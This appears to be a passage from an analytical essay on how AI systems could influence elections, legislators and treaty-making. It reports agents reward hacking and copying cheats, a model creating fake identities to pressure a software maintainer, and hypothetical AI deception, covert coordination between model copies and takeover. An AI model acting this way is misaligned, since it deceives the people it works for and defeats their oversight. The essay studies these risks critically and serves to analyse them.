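In June 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, by 50.7 percent to 49.3. Yes would have won if about 23,000 No voters had switched sides. Suppose the Yes campaign could have texted every voter an invitation to talk to a persuasive AI.

Few people reply to political texts from an AI assistant. In a 2026 race for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, an assistant texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters and a little over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at a company that runs such campaigns gave a higher reply rate of 5 to 10 percent. He said that 10 to 20 percent of those who reply exchange ten or more texts, which means that only 0.5 to 2 percent of recipients have a long conversation.

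The gain for Yes is the share of voters who talk to the AI multiplied by the change in their support. The first row of the table below assumes that support among these voters rises by 10 points, similar to the effect on opposing voters in Canada and Poland. The second assumes that 40 percent of that rise remains after a month. The third is a guess at the effect if many voters asked their usual chatbot about the treaty and its answers slightly favoured it.

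| How voters meet the AI | Share who talk to it | Effect left on polling day | Gain for Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign texts just before the vote | 1% | 10 points | 0.1 points |
| Campaign texts a month earlier | 1% | 4 points | 0.04 points |
| Their usual chatbot | 40% | 2 points | 0.8 points |

The Yes campaign needed another 0.7 points to win. Its AI would have had to talk to 7 percent of voters just before polling day, or 17.5 percent a month earlier. A No campaign using the same model would have cancelled much of the gain. The Yes campaign could also have used the AI to get its supporters to the polls, but persuading an opponent to switch improves the margin by two votes, twice as much as getting one more supporter to vote.

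The third row shows how a weak effect could matter more than a strong one if it reached enough people. A chatbot that voters already use does not have to persuade them to talk to it.

Denmark approved the Maastricht Treaty in a second referendum in 1993, with 56.7 percent in favour, after its partners had agreed to exempt it from parts of the treaty, including the common currency. Other things had also changed since the first vote, but an AI might do more for a treaty by finding exemptions both sides could accept than by arguing for the original text.

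### Legislators and ministers

A modest effect could matter much more in a parliament. Suppose a treaty is two votes short and ten undecided members each have a 10 percent chance of supporting it. If they decide independently, the treaty has a 26 percent chance of passing. If an AI raises each member's chance of supporting it to 20 percent, the treaty's chance of passing rises to 62 percent. In practice, legislators often follow their party, so persuading a party's leader could matter more than persuading any of the ten.

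None of the persuasion experiments involved ministers or legislators, and the effects on them may be smaller for several reasons. In the debater study, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. All the persuaders were strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts. A minister also hears from rival officials, each of whom can use AI to prepare a case.

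How ministers receive advice could also matter. An aide who cuts an AI's argument to a one-page memo removes most of the volume that made it persuasive. A minister who talks to the chatbot without staff present is in much the same position as the volunteers.

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, come closer to official decisions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received a recommendation, which could be wrong, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. After AI advice, the probability of changing their answer was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those in the middle and 16 percent among those with the most. A little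 familiarity with AI may therefore make officials rely on it more.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for members of the public of similar age and education, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested.

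Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials, close to the 516 in the study. That total therefore seems to include trials in which people had already given the right answer and kept it. For the same reason, the reported rates at which people gave in to wrong advice are probably too low.

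Too little trust in a machine can be as dangerous as too much. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. A diplomat who distrusted AI could similarly dismiss an accurate warning that a rival was about to walk out of talks.

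Cadets are not senior officials, and they can check an aircraft's wings, whereas a minister who asks whether a rival is bluffing may never learn the answer. Robyn Scott's warning about people who stop checking has some support in earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues, in which people showed more automation bias with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

### Leaders who consult chatbots

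In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, for example to ask what others had done. His spokesman said Kristersson did not give them security-sensitive information. Records released earlier that year showed that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian envoy, has described going further and asking a model what an agreement might look like.

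These cases show that people near the top of government consult chatbots themselves rather than leaving it to their staff. None of the cases shows that a decision would have been different without the chatbot, so there is no proof that these people rely on chatbots. Even if a log showed that a leader planned to reject an offer, asked a chatbot and then accepted, the chatbot might not have changed the leader's mind, since the leader might have wanted an excuse to accept. As with ministries, the public examples probably leave out the most consequential uses.

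### Whose influence it is

Suppose country B's parliament narrowly approves a fisheries treaty with country A after many members have talked to AI systems. Whether an AI steered the result depends on who chose the systems' arguments.

If A's government instructed an AI to lobby B's legislators, A would be doing the lobbying, as in older forms of foreign lobbying, but with a cheaper and more persuasive lobbyist. According to the debater study, covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way conversations. Labelling messages as AI-generated might not protect B, because earlier research has not found that it makes them less persuasive. Naming the sponsor could protect B better. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a model is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased, and B's legislators would probably regard an AI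 working for A as biased.

An AI could also tilt the vote without anyone ordering it to, if most of B's legislators asked the same popular model about the treaty. Since the number of claims matters so much, the model might favour the treaty because its training data contained more arguments for it than against. The election experiments showed a similar imbalance, with chatbots making more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones in all three countries. In a commentary that Nature Asia (2025) quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know", even when they are instructed to remain truthful. The AI would have steered by the unauthorised route if nobody had chosen which side the model would favour and a different model would have reversed the vote. The influence would be the company's if it had chosen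 the side deliberately.

An AI might also seek influence for itself, without anyone asking it to. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that a model in one of its tests had created fake online identities to pressure a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems with their own goals could try to persuade the people who are supposed to audit them.

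In politics, such behaviour could begin with an ordinary instruction. If A's fisheries ministry told an AI agent to get the treaty ratified, the agent might send B's legislators letters from hundreds of invented fishermen. The AI would have chosen this deception to reach the ministry's goal, and if the letters altered the result of the vote, its choice would have changed what both countries did. A legislator's staff could detect the deception by trying to phone some of the fishermen.

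## Long projects and groups of AI agents

The negotiators of New START needed a year to agree on a text, and ratification took another ten months. Teams did this work, and an AI system that took it over would probably also be a group of agents. The best agents can now finish some software projects that would take a skilled person a week, but they are much less reliable on the messier jobs that employers give them. In experiments, a single agent that broke the rules could also lead most of its team to break them.

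### How researchers measure long tasks

The standard measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete is its 50 percent time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. This is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates these lengths by timing skilled professionals on a set of software tasks. An agent then tries each task six times, and its chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

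METR fits a curve to these results. On a task that takes a person time *t*, the agent's chance of success is roughly 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ), where *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 0.65, the agent succeeds on 43 percent of three-hour tasks and 80 percent of tasks that take about 14 minutes. A foreign ministry would probably care more about the task length at which the agent is 80 percent reliable than about the two-hour horizon, where it succeeds half the time.

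A time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can complete, and the agent can keep working for much longer than that. It could follow a negotiation for a year by reading each new message and updating its notes. METR also does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Much treaty work can be split into separate short problems, such as checking that each clause means the same in English and Russian. But deciding what to concede on inspections in return for a lower warhead limit can't be split up this way, because each decision affects what has to be decided next.

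In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, so the margin of error is wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The newest models may do better still, since METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

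If that pace continued, agents would be able to do tasks that take one person a year, about 2,000 hours, in the summer of 2028. This is a rough guide at best, partly because METR mostly had to estimate how long its new tasks take people, since few experts will spend weeks on a test. Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

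Some models also get results by cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

### Why real projects are harder

METR's tasks come with full instructions and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. Most work has neither. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their results as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

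AI companies' records of their own work show a similar gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, finish 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them. The agents were good at monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks in one area. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on real tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

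OpenAI's 46 percent and Naam's 16 minutes are compatible, because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. Both fit a curve with a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours. Naam's figures may be too low if staff sometimes assigned impossible tasks, an objection he discusses. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of employees.

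Agents have improved very quickly at paid freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

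This is weak evidence about diplomacy. A freelance client writes a brief, receives a finished design or program, and can see within days whether it is good. Nobody is trying to make the project fail. In a negotiation, the other side hides how far it will compromise and may want the talks to collapse. The result of a negotiation can also take years to become clear. Negotiators finished START II in January 1993, and it was years before anyone could be sure that it would never take effect.

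Slow results also make it harder to train an AI for the work. Companies improve models at coding and mathematics by letting them attempt many problems and rewarding correct answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this is harder where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. It reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though, and Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to say how fast the gap is closing.

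Pozniak and Sania propose dividing foreign-policy work into small tasks that researchers can test separately, and having people combine the results. Suppose a treaty project has 20 stages, an agent gets each right 95 percent of the time, and one mistake spoils the treaty. The project then succeeds only 36 percent of the time. If a checker catches four out of five mistakes, the project succeeds 82 percent of the time. A ministry could use people as the checkers, but having agents check one another would be cheaper.

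### Whether agents cooperate

Researchers often use the Prisoner's Dilemma to study cooperation. Suppose two countries decide each year whether to keep a secret promise to limit their missiles. If both keep it, each gets 3 points, and if both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that country gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single year, each country does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other does.

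Repetition can change this. Suppose each round has a chance *w* of being followed by another, and each country keeps the promise until the other breaks it. Keeping it is then worth an average total of 3/(1 − *w*) points. Breaking it brings 5 points now and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it when *w* is at least one half.

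Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models play repeated versions of this game in tournaments and collected nearly 32,000 decisions. Payne reports that Google's Gemini exploited opponents who cooperated and retaliated against those who did not; OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents and scored disastrously; and Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponents. The models' written reasoning took account of both the opponent's strategy and how long the game might last.

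Two countries with cooperative agents might therefore keep a treaty that would fail if one of them switched to a supplier with more ruthless agents. But the models in these tournaments date from 2025, and a new version could behave differently. The Prisoner's Dilemma also appears in many textbooks, so a model may recognise the game and play it as the textbooks advise. In Payne's later crisis games, two copies of Claude quickly turned to nuclear weapons against each other, so cooperation in one game doesn't guarantee cooperation in another.

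Groups have more trouble when they share a resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues gave five agents a lake with up to 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever the agents left each month doubled, up to that limit, so each could safely take 10 tonnes from a full lake. If each took 12, the stock would fall to 80 tonnes, then to 40, and run out in the third month. Even the best model sustained its shared resources to the end in fewer than 54 percent of runs. The agents did better when they could talk, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

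Current models would probably do the arithmetic easily, since they are far more capable than those of 2024. But they might still overfish if each one represented a government that wanted a larger catch.

### How cheating spreads

Agents that work for the same government have less reason to compete, but they can learn bad habits from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to report a problem they could not solve. An agent cheated if its code passed the faulty test. Vaid counted 20,111 agents, but this total counts an agent again for each round it worked, so there were roughly 12,000 separate agents.

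Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 33 percent of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. After seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, agents cheated 94 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for agents who had seen only honest work.

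Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. When another AI reviewed the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheats in the team's record cheated too. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. The results suggest that agents copied cheats both because they took acceptance as permission and because the cheats gave them a method, since every honest solution they had seen failed the test.

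Warnings worked better if they arrived early. When the record showed a cheat but not whether the system had accepted it, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent of agents over three rounds on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on another. Cheating therefore does not always spread, and the task can matter as much as an agent's neighbours.

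The habit also faded when a new agent took over. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on 70 percent of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not. When a new agent started with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. A ministry could limit the damage by starting new agents regularly, but it would lose some of the continuity that a long negotiation needs.

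About 80 percent of Vaid's agents ran on a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models also copied cheats, at different rates. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, but an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) that Vaid cites.

All these tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. But something similar could happen in treaty monitoring. Suppose a ministry has 50 agents check a rival's missile bases, and its software marks a base as checked when an agent attaches a satellite image. One agent finds this month's image clouded over and attaches last month's. If the software accepts it, agents with the same problem may do the same, and the ministry could declare that its rival had complied at bases no agent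 had seen that month. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before the system accepts any work, which here would mean checking the date of each image.

Models also differ in how readily they cheat without an example to follow. The security start-up Gray Swan measures this in 25 scenarios, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) gave these results in early December. The last column shows what the rates would mean for a project of 20 similar tasks, if cheating on one task did not affect the likelihood of cheating on the others.

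| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Chance of at least one cheat in 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 81% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Over 99% |

Ordinary diplomatic work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than a safety test, so the last column probably overstates the risk. Even so, a ministry's choice of model could matter more than its written rules. A low rate for one agent is also weak evidence of how a team will behave, as Vaid's experiments showed.

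### When several governments consult the same model

Copies of a model that advise different governments can also influence events together without seeing one another's work. This matters for catastrophic risk because governments normally check each other. An ally may question a bad plan, or a rival may refuse to join it.

Nobody outside government can count how many ministries rely on the same model. According to Pozniak and Sania, secrecy makes it hard to assess how dependent governments are, and a ministry that has built its data systems around one supplier may find it difficult to leave. Some publicly known cases involve the same company, OpenAI. A Swedish prime minister and a British technology secretary both used ChatGPT, and a state agency built Albania's Diella with OpenAI's technology. But governments that fear an American "kill switch" have good reason to choose another supplier.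 Rivals such as the United States and China are also unlikely to trust each other's models with secrets, so allies are more likely to share a model than rivals are.

Copies of a model could give similar advice without communicating, because they have the same training. If a model has learned to favour delay, it may recommend delay in ten capitals on the same day. The consistent styles in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments suggest that models have such tendencies. There is stronger evidence that copies would not agree exactly, because Jensen and colleagues found that a model's advice on escalation often changes when someone repeats the question or asks it for another country. So copies would probably lean the same way more often than they would give identical advice.

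A bias shared by allies' AI systems is enough to weaken an alliance's defences against error. Suppose three allies each ask an AI whether a rival's exercise is preparation for an attack, and each system has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, at least two of the three will be wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If all three use the same model and its errors always coincide, they will all be wrong 10 percent of the time. Each ally might also take the others' agreement as confirmation. A software update could introduce a fault in all three systems at once, and an enemy that learned to mislead the model could deceive all three allies.

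Using different models would help, but perhaps not completely, since the American, French and Chinese models that Choi and colleagues tested shared a bias about UN votes.

The same fault in a model can produce opposite advice for two rivals. Vaid notes that models tend to agree with their users. In the territory example, A's true chance of winning is 0.6, and the two sides lose a deal if their estimates of that chance differ by more than 0.2. Suppose both governments use the same flattering model, and A comes to believe its chance of winning is 0.75 while B comes to believe its own is 0.55. B then puts A's chance at 0.45, so the estimates differ by 0.3, and the bargaining range disappears because both governments are overconfident.

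A different error could still allow a deal. If the model gave both sides an estimate of 0.7 for A's chance of winning, A would accept any share above 60 and B would concede up to 80. B might concede too much, because it would actually do better to fight than to concede more than 70. Whether a shared error causes war therefore depends on whether the model gives both sides the same estimate.

### What deliberate joint action would take

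None of this requires the models to intend anything. To coordinate governments deliberately, copies of a model would first have to favour an outcome that nobody had assigned, and keep favouring it in separate conversations with different clients. The experiments provide little evidence of such a common aim. A ruthless or cooperative style is not a political goal. The agents in Vaid's teams cheated to pass their own tests, and the model that invented online identities in a British government test was pursuing a task its testers had set, though models given similar tasks could choose similarly harmful means.

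Each copy would also need to know, or guess, that other copies were advising the relevant governments. Models can reason about what an opponent will do, as they did in both of Payne's studies, and a model might find it easier to predict a copy of itself than a different model. But a model advising the Polish government usually has no way to find out which model the German government is using. Recognising a copy would not guarantee cooperation, because a copy working for another government has different instructions.

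The copies would then have to choose actions that fit together. They could do this without communicating if one option stood out, such as always advising against a strike. A more complicated plan, in which one government delays a vote until another has moved its troops, would require communication. Ministries normally keep their systems separate, which makes communication harder, but AI agents that exchanged treaty drafts would have a shared text they could use. Vaid showed that behaviour can spread through shared work, but the agents in that case copied a method that was in plain view, and nothing suggests that they planned together.

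Finally, officials in several countries would have to act on the advice without noticing the pattern. That would be easier if overworked staff had stopped checking the advice, and the secrecy around government AI would keep outsiders from comparing it. However, agents sometimes report each other. Vaid describes a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which agents told the rest of their group about a cheat, though they had no means of stopping it.

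One report to the right official could expose the whole effort. If ten copies each decided independently and had a 90 percent chance of going along with a plan, all ten would go along only 35 percent of the time. But copies of one model may not decide independently, because whatever led one to go along or refuse could lead the others to do the same.

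## What would have to change, and how to measure it

Copies of one model could deliberately steer several governments only if several unlikely steps all succeeded. An AI that governments chose to put in charge would also depend on several steps succeeding, but outsiders could observe most of them.

### Conditions for the authorised route

Before an AI can make a decision that binds two governments, it has to be good enough at the work, and both governments have to give it a mandate. If the governments are rivals, each also has to rely on a system the other helped choose, and both need a way to check it.

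| Condition | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Adequate skill | In a blind trial with serving diplomats, including some who lie, judges rate the AI's deals at least as highly as the diplomats' |
| A mandate from two governments | Both publish the limits within which the AI may make or accept offers |
| Reliance by rivals | A treaty names an AI monitor, and a government complies with a finding against itself |
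| A way to check the AI | Both sides can rerun the agreed version on the same evidence, and they publish how often people overrule it |

A published mandate shows little about how much an AI decides unless it includes the limits on those decisions. If two countries let an AI set their shared fishing catch between 40,000 and 60,000 tonnes, it makes a real choice for them, but if the range is 49,000 to 51,000, people have already made nearly all of the choice.

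Reliance is harder to judge, because a government loses nothing by accepting findings in its favour. One finding that it follows to its own disadvantage is stronger evidence of reliance than ten that favour it.

The rate at which people overrule the AI can also mislead. Suppose officials overrule 1 percent of a monitor's findings. The monitor may be almost always right, or the officials may have stopped reading. The two governments could find out by planting known errors in the findings. If officials catch only 4 of 20 planted errors, they probably catch about one in five real ones too, so an overrule rate of 1 percent would mean the monitor is wrong about 5 percent of the time.

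### Conditions for the unauthorised route

To affect global politics without being put in charge, an AI needs access to decisions and influence over the people who make them. It gets access when officials consult it or read what it drafts. Access and influence are enough for a single accident, such as when a quirk in a shared model leads two allies to oppose sanctions. To keep steering politics for months, an AI would also need an aim that persists across new conversations and new versions of the model. That aim would come either from the AI itself or from a human who directs it.

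| Condition | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Access to decisions | Contracts or audits show two governments preparing the same decision with the same model |
| Influence over people | Officials who receive different models at random recommend different policies |
| Persistence | An agent carries an aim that nobody gave it into new conversations, or keeps running after its operators try to stop it |
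| Goals or a director | Tests find a model pushing one political outcome for different clients, or investigators find who planted that preference |

If an intelligence service had secretly trained the model to favour its own country, the AI would be steering only in the choices that the service left to it. The governments using the model would still have lost control of their joint policy.

Access is the easiest condition to meet. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that new American diplomats now receive training in AI tools when they join. Influence would be fairly easy to test. A ministry could give half its officers one model and half another, have them all work on the same file, and compare their recommendations. But evidence about persistence and goals would mostly be in logs that governments and AI companies keep secret, so finding no public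 signs of them is less reassuring than finding no public signs of a mandate or a treaty.

### What pushes governments to delegate

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for states to hand work to AI: competition with other states, cheaper and faster administration, and control. Control here means that an AI, if its owners can keep it in check, does not take bribes, build its own power base or refuse orders on principle. That might appeal to a leader who distrusts the foreign ministry.

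Speed matters much less in treaty-making than in a military crisis. If two ministries exchange 20 replies and each takes a week, the exchange lasts almost five months. AI negotiators that answered within an hour would finish in less than a day. But if ratification then took ten months, as it did for New START, the whole process would be only about a third shorter. In a military crisis, a government may have to act before its analysts can advise it.

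Rivalry pushes governments towards their own AI negotiators more than towards a shared one. If a rival's negotiator improves, a government has reason to improve its own, but no similar reason to trust a mediator that the rival also uses. So competition could make AI representatives common while leaving authorised steering as rare as before.

Staff cuts are the most concrete pressure. The US Senior Foreign Service, whose members are the diplomatic equivalent of generals, shrank from about 1,200 people in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says*. Dozens of ambassador posts were vacant that month (Heflin, 2026, *What happens when the State Department loses its institutional memory?*).

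The State Department's current use of AI tools does not come close to filling this gap. Will reports an official's estimate that StateChat saves each person there about two hours a week. If all 725 remaining senior diplomats saved that much, they would gain 1,450 hours a week, or the work of about 36 people, but the service has lost about 475. To make up the difference with AI, the department would have to give it whole tasks instead of using it to help staff work faster. There is no public evidence that the department plans to do this.

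A ministry may also find that AI is worst at the work that suffers most from the cuts. *Trust is Gone* (2026), from the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, attributes a loss of expertise to mass layoffs and forced resignations. In the accompanying summary, *The State of the U.S. Foreign Service* (2026), 65 percent of respondents cited harm to relationships with foreign counterparts, more than any other area. The union opposes the cuts, and its angriest members may have been the most likely to respond. But relationships would be the hardest part of the work for an AI to take over, because a foreign minister who takes a call from an old acquaintance may not take one from an AI.

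Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the US Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He was talking about IT work, and he wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and to report back. An official from US Customs and Border Protection at the same event disagreed and wanted to keep people involved. Rojas's remark is therefore weak evidence about diplomacy, but his reasoning would apply to any ministry that loses staff faster than it loses work. Such a ministry would have more reason to delegate to AI and fewer people to check the results.

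### What holds governments back

Treaty law still requires a person to sign, and distrust of foreign models limits what rivals will share. Leaders have also made political promises. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

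The promise will probably not become a detailed rule soon. In the same month, scores of countries ended UN talks on autonomous weapons by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules (Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). States are slow to restrict AI, but an AI mediator or monitor would need a similar agreement among states, and there is no reason to expect that agreement to come faster.

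Secrecy slows delegation too, because an AI that settles a dispute needs information that officials may not even share with their colleagues. Accountability is another obstacle, because a minister who accepts a bad treaty has to defend it personally in parliament, and saying that the system recommended it is a poor defence. But leaders sometimes want to shift blame, and a neutral AI's proposal could serve that purpose as well as foreign pressure did at the Bonn summit.

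Public resistance is the hardest to predict. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that people have often organised against disruptive technology, from the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811–12 to the American screenwriters who struck for limits on AI in 2023. He admits that the early revolts often had little lasting direct effect, but notes that the workers AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. But people resist most readily when they can see what they are losing, and voters who would notice an AI foreign minister might never learn that a human one asks an AI what to concede.

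### Gradual drift

Kulveit and colleagues think that humans could lose influence without any AI seizing power. In their account, states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over this work, the state needs its citizens less, much as governments funded by oil can ignore their taxpayers. Elections continue and politicians still make the decisions, but they increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, and politicians who resist doing this lose out to the others.

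In diplomacy, this would blur the two routes. Each government would authorise every small step, from summaries to drafts to recommendations, without anyone ever deciding to let AI shape what governments do together.

Jedlička objects that the theory includes only feedback that makes things worse. In it, people never notice, protest or reverse course, and it predicts a global result even though the United States, the European Union and China adopt AI under very different rules. Another problem is that competition eliminates cautious states much more slowly than cautious companies, except in war. A company that insists on human decisions may go bankrupt within a year, but a state with slow diplomats keeps its territory and its seat at the UN.

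A serious public mistake by an AI would help to test the two accounts. If Jedlička is right, an error that embarrassed a foreign ministry should lead to new limits on AI and perhaps a campaign against it. Evidence that ministries had apologised and kept delegating to AI would favour the account given by Kulveit and colleagues.

### A treaty between AIs

In the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems arrange a treaty themselves. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent, to build AI that speeds up AI research. According to Knowt's study notes on the scenario, the race leads in 2028 to a treaty with tamper-evident chips and an AI called Consensus-1 to enforce it. But the actual agreement is between the two sides' AIs, neither of which shares its makers' goals. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read the scenario, including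 US Vice President Vance.

This story combines both routes. The governments give Consensus-1 a mandate and rely on it, so they have formally authorised its power. But they have no way to check it, and the AIs that arranged the deal had goals of their own. A forecaster who counted only signed mandates would mistakenly record a diplomatic success.

The scenario shows how such a thing could happen, but it is not evidence that it will. Each added detail, such as the race, the hidden goals and the joint enforcer, makes the whole story less likely, even if it makes the story easier to imagine. The same team, the AI Futures Project, has also explored other outcomes. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only a month behind. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe, the United States and China reach a verified deal that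 delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040.

### A takeover within months

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, fears a much faster loss of control. In a November lecture, he warned of a meaningful risk that AI would take over within six to 12 months, and of "something like a coin flip" within three years if companies build as fast as they can (Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*). He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers do not slow down.

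If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, these numbers imply that superintelligence would lead to a takeover at least 30 percent of the time. Christiano mainly worries that AI companies will automate their own research, improve their systems very quickly and lose control of them. He says weak security would make it hard to stop, since a rival could steal the technology and carry on.

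Christiano knows the technology well, and he was speaking as a private citizen. He acknowledged that few people share his view that companies should stop improving their training algorithms now (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, which he called subjective judgements. Constantin reports that Christiano cited hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems as one reason for raising his estimate.

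Christiano's forecast is about AI overthrowing governments, not coordinating them. An AI that overthrew governments would not need a mandate, a mediator's reputation or 67 votes in the Senate. But an AI powerful enough to do that could probably also manipulate governments without overthrowing them, and might do so if it drew less attention. If he is right, most of the obstacles that slow authorised coordination would give little protection against such an AI.

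### Power and legitimacy

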